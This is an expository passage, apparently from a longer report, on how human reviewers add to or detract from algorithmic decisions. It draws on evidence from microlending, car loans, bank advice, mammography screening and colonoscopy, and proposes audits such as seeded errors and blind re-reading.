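Two field experiments in microlending, or making very small loans, varied what evaluators could see. For *1+1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian lender. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, some evaluators saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited shopping malls or hospitals. The researchers also varied whether evaluators received the AI's recommendation and the reasons for it.

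| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The lender, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the long list of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the long list | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its reasons, with the long list | 3.1% |

By this measure, people and AI together did better than either alone, which happened in few of the medical experiments. Evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the long list and the reasons.

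Lu and Zhang think the AI's reasons drew evaluators' attention to unfamiliar facts, which they then connected with others the AI had overlooked. In an invented example, the AI counts frequent hospital visits against an applicant because they suggest illness. An evaluator who sees this reason looks through the file and finds that the applicant works at the hospital. She needs the reason to know what to look for and the longer file to find it.

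Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied the same two features to study when evaluators should override an algorithm. Joint decisions again beat those of people or the algorithm alone. The most useful signal was a contradiction in the algorithm's reasoning, such as a recommendation to refuse an applicant that listed a long record of punctual payments among the main reasons. Evaluators who noticed such contradictions were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did.

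In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it but made their overrides more selective. They wrongly refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results.

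Evaluators made worse decisions when they disagreed with the algorithm too often, which the break-even test explains. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An evaluator who overrides 30 recommendations and is right in 20 of those cases reduces the errors to 40. If she overrides 200, she might correct 35 of the algorithm's errors, but she also reverses 165 correct recommendations and ends up with 180 errors. The algorithm makes few mistakes, so once she has found the obvious ones, most further overrides will be wrong.

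Reasons helped more here than heatmaps did in the medical experiments. This may be because an evaluator can check a stated reason such as "low income" against the file in seconds, while a coloured patch on an X-ray still needs interpreting. But Lu and Zhang worked on both microlending studies, which have very similar designs, so another team should replicate the result before lenders rely on it.

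For an earlier paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether borrowers would repay, with help from a risk score. The participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also used it in a biased way. Because they were lay people who had no lending experience and could not phone applicants, the results may not apply well to trained evaluators who have 70 facts to consider. They are more relevant to loan officers who have only a score and two minutes to decide.

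### Gender bias in people and models

Lu and Zhang's AI relied heavily on applicants' online gaming to judge their creditworthiness. Men play more than women, so this created a gender gap in the AI's decisions. Evaluators who saw the long list and the AI's reasons narrowed the gap, apparently because a reason such as gaming made them reconsider the case.

This is encouraging, because even an officer who can't see patterns across applicants can see that gaming is an odd reason to grant or refuse a loan. But the method works only when the biased factor looks suspicious. If the AI had used job titles that differ between men and women, the evaluator might have found the reason sensible.

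Evaluators also have biases. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that loan evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly because they believed women were more creditworthy. If a model favours men and its reviewers favour women, the gender gap will shrink even if the reviewers assess applications no more carefully. A lender that sees its gap narrow should therefore check whether individual overrides were correct before attributing the change to better judgement.

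### A banker's final say

Human involvement may also affect what customers do with a recommendation. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The investment decision resembles a loan officer's, because the investor loses money if the borrower defaults.

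In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and could then revise both. They had the final say, and they earned money for correct recommendations. Their ratings moved towards the AI's, but their final recommendation still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases.

The bankers' final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had too few bankers and loans to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. But it suggests that the bankers' frequent disagreement with the AI didn't greatly reduce accuracy, perhaps because the AI was right only 73% of the time on its test data and left many errors to correct.

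In the second stage, customers at two branches made investment decisions about ten of the loans, received advice and decided again. Some received the AI's advice, and others received the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans, and following it more left customers better off.

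Customers followed the bankers' advice about as closely when the researchers described it as coming from a banker alone, so they do not seem to have thought a person and an AI were particularly accurate together. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust.

If customers respond to the banker's presence and not to the quality of her review, token approval would presumably reassure them just as well. A bank with poor software could then use a banker's name to get customers to follow bad advice. The customers in this study were investors who were free to ignore the advice, unlike loan applicants, who cannot ignore a refusal.

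### The borrowers nobody sees

Most of these experiments measure success by whether borrowers repay, which leaves out applicants who never got a loan. A low default rate can mean that a lender chose well or that it refused almost everyone. Suppose that officers and software each decide on 1,000 similar applicants, and that 900 in each group would repay. As before, a repaid loan earns the lender 600 dollars and a default costs it 5,400.

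| | Officers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 800 | 500 |
| Defaults | 48 | 20 |
| Default rate among loans made | 6% | 4% |
| Profit | 192,000 dollars | 180,000 dollars |
| Good applicants refused | 148 | 420 |

The software has the lower default rate but earns less, and it turns away 272 more people who would have repaid. The lender can see every row of the table except the last. Because rejecting more applicants can lower the default rate, the 3.1% rate in Lu and Zhang's experiment would be less impressive if those evaluators had also approved far fewer loans.

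Random assignment partly solves the problem of not knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. A refused applicant brings the lender neither profit nor loss, so the lender can compare two methods by total profit per application. Jansen and colleagues report profit per loan, which is a weaker measure, though this matters less because the software and the underwriters produced roughly equal numbers of loans. Total profit still cannot show which refusals were mistakes, which an applicant or a regulator would want to know.

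The gap also distorts any assessment of overrides, because an officer's refusals can't be checked against repayments. An officer who is too strict can therefore look better than a lenient colleague with equally good judgement.

Researchers can test people on old loans, as Yang and colleagues did, because the outcomes are known. But lenders approved all of these loans, so the test leaves out the applicants they turned away. At BancaMia, officers similarly dropped weak candidates before the committees met, and the bank kept no information about them. The committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score.

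A lender can also use the repayment records of approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants with similar data would have repaid, a method called *reject inference*. This is a poor way to evaluate officers because it assumes that two people with the same data are equally likely to repay, even if the officer approved one and refused the other. The assumption is false if she refused one of them because of something useful she learned on the phone, and the lender is trying to test whether she learns anything useful that way.

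Credit bureau records can also help estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, since some of them borrow elsewhere. But those loans may have different terms, and applicants whom every lender refuses have no repayments to examine. Lenders can also compare strict and lenient loan officers if applications are assigned at random, so that each officer receives a similar mix. The extra loans that lenient officers make show how some of the applicants refused by strict officers would have repaid, but not how applicants whom every officer would refuse would have repaid.

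The most direct method is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. For applicants with a 16% chance of default, just above the lender's upper cut-off, the expected loss is $360 per loan. At a 40% chance of default, it is $1,800, and defaulting also harms the borrowers. A lender is therefore likely to test only applicants near the cut-off. A reliable applicant whose estimated risk has risen to 40% because of a stranger's default will probably be left out of the sample.

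## What the records of working lenders and hospitals show

The records that lenders and hospitals keep can cover a recession, a change in pay or a gradual loss of skill, which experiments rarely last long enough to include. They also cover thousands of decisions by people with real salaries, targets and workloads.

The drawback is that most of these cases were not assigned at random. If doctors open a diagnostic program only when a case puzzles them, those patients may do worse than the others even if the program helps every one of them, because their cases were harder to begin with. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can see, or look for situations in which something close to chance decided how each case was handled.

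### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a small business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Loan officers there decided applications alone from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 a model decided every application automatically. In mid-2023 the company made the model advisory and hired experienced officers from other lenders to make the decisions.

The company brought the officers back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to cover the expected losses. Stronger competition also pushed it to lend to a wider range of business owners, for whom soft information presumably matters more. The return of the officers is weak evidence that the automatic system had failed, because the market changed at the same time. Chen and colleagues do not compare profits across the three periods.

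A customer officer first helps the applicant complete the form and collects the business's accounts. The model combines these with more than 20,000 other variables and recommends approval or refusal. In either case, it also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer. The loan officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, decides, and records the reasons.

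The officers were free to override the model and often did. The study covers 18,490 approved loans from 2024, and officers approved 61% of them against the model's recommendation. On average, they set credit limits 27% higher than the model's suggestion and charged 14.5% interest instead of the suggested 18.2%.

To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with the estimated profit under the model's recommendation. Actual profit averaged 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated average of 12,109 yuan. But the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans. The extra 1,044 yuan per loan also has to cover the officers' time, including their meetings with applicants they refused.

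The estimate relies on strong assumptions. The researchers assumed that with a lower limit, the borrower would have drawn proportionally less and repaid just as reliably. They also assumed that if the model recommended refusal, the company would have lent other people the amount the model suggested, at the previous month's average interest rate. A higher limit therefore usually counts as a contribution by the officer if the borrower repays. When the researchers assumed instead that borrowers would have drawn the same amount wherever the model's limit allowed it, the effects described below became much weaker.

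Generous lending may also look safer at this company than it would elsewhere. About 16% of the loans had a payment more than ten days late, but the company nearly always recovered the principal. Its methods can include contacting a borrower's relatives and business partners to shame the borrower into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy.

### When the officers added value

The officers added more profit when they wrote in their notes that a borrower's family would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. The model had data on the debt but not the reason for it, so it could not predict that the borrowing was unlikely to continue.

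Officers added less when they came from the same province as the borrower, when they worked at the busiest hours or around public holidays, and when they had fallen behind in approvals. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. The table shows how much more or less profit officers added in particular circumstances, in yuan per 100 yuan lent.

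| Circumstance | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer recorded family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer recorded good business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer was behind in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

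The first two figures for early 2024 and the −0.31 could all be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that officers made better use of what they learned, and favoured people from home less, once bad loans could cost them money. Their results for borrowers with several loans were worse, however. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, because the model is good at such complicated cases and officers changed its recommendations anyway. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the records do not include officers' reasons for changing recommendations.

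The company separated its lending department from its sales department at about the same time, so the new pay criteria may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also left out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying, which probably removed more of the later loans.

The sample contains only approved loans because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on the applicants it refuses. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the company says its officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model would accept. Nearly all the missing applicants would then be people whom both would refuse. The records can't confirm the company's claim, because they exclude any good applicants whom officers turned away against the model's advice. The 61% is also not an override rate for refusals, which can't be calculated without knowing how many of the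 model's refusals the officers confirmed.

Other lenders' records support the findings about tiredness and workload. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) found that soft information led to worse loans at an American credit union when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that officers with limited attention at a large Chinese bank were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without careful review. An overworked officer may therefore be a worse safeguard for the applicants who most need one.

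### Car loans after the pandemic began

A model learns from past borrowers, so a sudden change in the economy can make its estimates wrong for many applicants at once. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether human underwriters coped better. American lenders that sell bundles of car loans to investors must publish data on each loan, including whether software or a person approved it.

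Lenders send their software the easier cases, so a simple comparison of automatic and human decisions would mislead. But at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the share of automatic approvals jumped at particular credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by about 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers who score 718 and 722 are nearly the same, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from how the lender handled them.

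Crossing the cut-off does not make every loan automatic, so Khoei had to scale up the difference in defaults. Suppose it raises the share of automatic loans by 8.5 percentage points and the default rate by 0.3 points. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, the loans that switched from people to software must default about 3.5 points more often (0.3 divided by 0.085).

Before the pandemic, automatic and manual loans near the cut-offs defaulted at about the same rate. This fits the randomised car-loan study, in which software had its largest advantage among borrowers with lower scores. Among loans made after the pandemic began, automatic loans had a higher default rate than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within a year and 14.3 percentage points within three years.

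The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of all loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 points. Because the method divides one small difference by another, a modest error in either can produce a very large estimate.

A broader comparison showed smaller differences. Default rates within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that relied entirely on software than at those that also used underwriters. The increase in defaults within one year was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The two groups of lenders may differ in other ways, but the two comparisons have different weaknesses and their results point in the same direction.

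Khoei suggests that underwriters realised that government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in certain industries. The loans they approved were smaller and shorter than the automatic ones, which is consistent with greater caution. The automatic loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new repayment data.

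If underwriters did better in the crisis, lenders had good reason to send them more applications. Yet lenders that used both methods reduced their automatic share by only 2.6 percentage points. Their underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to hire and train. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters at all. In the earlier example, a lender with 1,000 applications a month spends 75 officer hours on 150 referrals. Sending officers another 2.6% of applications would take 13 more hours, but sending them another 20% would take 100 more hours and require more than twice the staff.

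A lender can therefore treat its underwriters partly as insurance, paying for some review that adds little in normal times. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how often such shocks occur and how quickly the lender can tighten its automatic rules instead. A manager who lowered the software's cut-off for default risk in March 2020 might have prevented many of the same losses without any manual review.

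### How officers use the facts in a file

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, a 2020 working paper by Miao Liu published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2022, examined where loan officers' judgement goes wrong. It used records from another Chinese small business lender, which had no scoring model between 2011 and 2015 and assigned borrowers to officers at random. Interest rates were fixed, so an officer's main decision about an approved borrower was how much to lend.

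Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment and tested it on the rest. In the test, Liu kept the loan sizes that officers had approved each month but assigned the larger ones to the borrowers the model rated as safer. Estimated profit rose by at least 38%. This increase is calculated, because nobody observed how those borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size.

A second set of models, which imitated each officer's decisions, indicated that officers relied on 25 to 56 variables, whereas 147 helped to predict repayment. Officers also tended to weigh each fact separately and miss how facts interact, such as when a level of education matters in one industry but not in another.

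The officers overreacted to striking bad news, such as a collapse in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers whose accounts showed it. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such sign in their accounts, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. Because this is 1.8 times as common among defaulters, it should raise an estimated default risk from 10% to about 16%.

But the same signs also led officers to find out more, for example by phoning the borrower. The part of their decisions that the file could not explain, Liu's measure of soft information, strongly predicted repayment. Officers seem to have chosen well whom to call, but misjudged how much weight to give the number that prompted the call. An advisory system could therefore have a model weigh the file and ask the officer to investigate whatever looks odd. The Zhejiang lender's half-hour meetings give officers a chance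 to do this.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have long used prescribing software that interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors commonly dismiss most of the warnings. Hospital managers can read the *override rate*, the share of warnings dismissed, directly from the log, so it is a tempting measure of how well doctors review advice.

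A high override rate shows that the software very often interrupts doctors with advice they do not take, but not whether they are right to reject it. A doctor should dismiss a warning about two interacting drugs if the patient has taken both safely for years. Another doctor may dismiss the same warning without reading it, and the log would record both dismissals the same way.

The table shows invented results for four reviewers. The first two each receive 1,000 drug warnings, of which 900 are false alarms. The other two each receive 1,000 credit recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

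| Reviewer | Overrides | Right to override | Wrong to override | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who reads the warnings | 900 | 880 | 20 | 40 |
| Doctor who dismisses 90% at random | 900 | 810 | 90 | 180 |
| Officer who reads the files | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Officer who overrides 3% at random | 30 | 2 | 28 | 76 |

The two doctors have the same override rate, as do the two officers, but in each pair one reviewer leaves far more errors uncorrected than the other. A manager who set a target override rate would miss this difference and might push the careful doctor to accept false alarms.

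Even the count of overrides can be misleading. A doctor might keep the prescription but order a blood test because of the warning, and the log would record an override although the warning had changed the patient's care. Another doctor might cancel the prescription to get rid of the warning, then enter the same prescription again a minute later.

Changes in the rate at which doctors dismiss warnings, and differences between doctors or between warnings, are more useful than the rate alone. If doctors suddenly dismiss twice as many warnings after a software update, the update probably contains a fault. If every doctor dismisses a particular warning, the hospital should consider removing it. If one doctor dismisses far more warnings than colleagues with similar patients, the hospital should review a sample of that doctor's cases. The panel in the second Penda trial reviewed a sample of cases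 and considered fewer than a third of the clinicians' responses justified.

### Radiologists' responses to warnings in PRAIM

PRAIM, the German mammography study that Vara cites for its certificate, recorded what radiologists did with individual warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the software helps. It labels clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. It also has a "safety net", which appears only if a radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious and the software has rated them highly suspicious. The safety net then marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

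Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this warning for 2,233. They accepted it for 1,077, of whom 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, about half. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, because a tumour that both readers dismissed may not become apparent for two or three years. The rejection rate would be the same whether 5% of them had cancer, which would mean about 58 dismissed cancers, or almost none did and the radiologists spared many healthy women a needless recall. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use later follow-up to find out how many had cancer.

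In the opposite kind of disagreement, radiologists sent 8,032 women whom the software had labelled normal to a conference of colleagues. The conference recalled 1,905 of them, and those recalls found 20 cancers. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found after an accepted warning. Overruling a "normal" label therefore seldom led to a cancer diagnosis, but it saved some women from being diagnosed late.

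Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a label. This could reflect automation bias or a sensible use of time, since clearly normal images need less attention. When the researchers later recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal", the AI group's advantage in detection fell from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate fell to 15% below the control group's. Reading these examinations therefore appears to have added recalls but few detections.

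The comparison between groups is less reliable than these counts, because radiologists could see the "normal" label before choosing whether to use the software. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations labelled "normal", then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their original analysis with one that gives more weight to comparable cases.

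This adjustment changed the results substantially. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the group without AI. The adjusted rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The AI group's advantage in cancers found grew from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000 women. Several checks supported the adjusted figures, but they cannot rule out every other reason a radiologist might have had for switching programs. Vara employed some of the researchers.

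In PRAIM, about 60% of the additional cancers were in situ tumours, which may never become dangerous, whereas most of the extra cancers in MASAI were invasive. PRAIM therefore leaves more doubt about how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

A doctor who relies on software may slowly lose the skill to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examthe effect at four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting polyps. It covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

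If the software caused this drop, it cut the doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and notes that the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain it. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian follow-up found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

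| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software but did not clearly keep the gain, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Some of these doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last period, and the group had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

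The two studies also covered different situations, because the Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work alone again. If so, both results could be right, and the main risk to a hospital would come from an outage or from examining a patient in a room without the software. The Norwegian doctors who were already experienced gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may also have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

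Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection, although the doctors' growing experience could again have masked one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures among doctors who had trained with such software, but the study followed only six doctors. A hospital could check its own doctors for a loss of skill by switching the software off for a random tenth of examinations and tracking the results.

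### Audits that measure review

A lender or hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers improve decisions has to check whether the reviewers and the model were right, both when they agreed and when they disagreed. Three audits can help, each with a different part of the problem.

*Seeded errors* are wrong outputs planted to measure how many a reviewer catches. Yin and colleagues would pay reviewers to find such errors. Over several months, a lender could insert 100 wrong recommendations among 5,000 ordinary files, for example by attaching another person's default to a good applicant's record. If officers catch 40, their estimated correction rate is 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 30% to 50%.

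The planted errors must resemble the model's own, because officers may easily notice a default that belongs to someone with a different date of birth but miss an income figure that is slightly too high. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, so the results reflect normal work only if the testing is continuous. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers change correct outputs to wrong ones.

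*Blind re-reading* measures how much the model's recommendation influences the reviewer. A second officer decides a random sample of the same files without seeing the model's output or the first decision. Suppose the first officers agreed with the model in 97% of cases and the blind officers in 85%. The gap suggests that the first group deferred to the model in about one case in eight. They may have been right to defer, since the model may be better than either group. In PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the software for 152,970 women, which came close to such a test by accident. But the radiologists chose which of them used it, so their readings are not a fair comparison.

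The outcomes of overrides show whether the reviewer or the model was right. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the model refused. The model gave them an average default risk of 20%, but only 12 default. The officers probably knew something that the model didn't take into account. But if the lender earns 600 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 5,400 on each default, it still loses 12,000 dollars on the 100 loans. The officers could pick the better risks among the refused applicants, but they approved too many.

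The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants whom officers refuse against the model's advice, to see whether they repay. This costs less than lending to people the model rejects, because the model rated these applicants as safe. If they repay as well as other borrowers with the same scores, the officers are turning away good customers. A hospital can follow up patients whose doctors rejected the AI's warning, as the PRAIM researchers intend to do.

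The outcomes of overrides don't include the errors that reviewers accepted, which are usually the ones the validation was meant to catch. A lender that checks only overrides could conclude that its officers have excellent judgement when they had closely reviewed only 30 of 1,000 files and accepted the rest without scrutiny. The lender needs the seeded errors to detect this.
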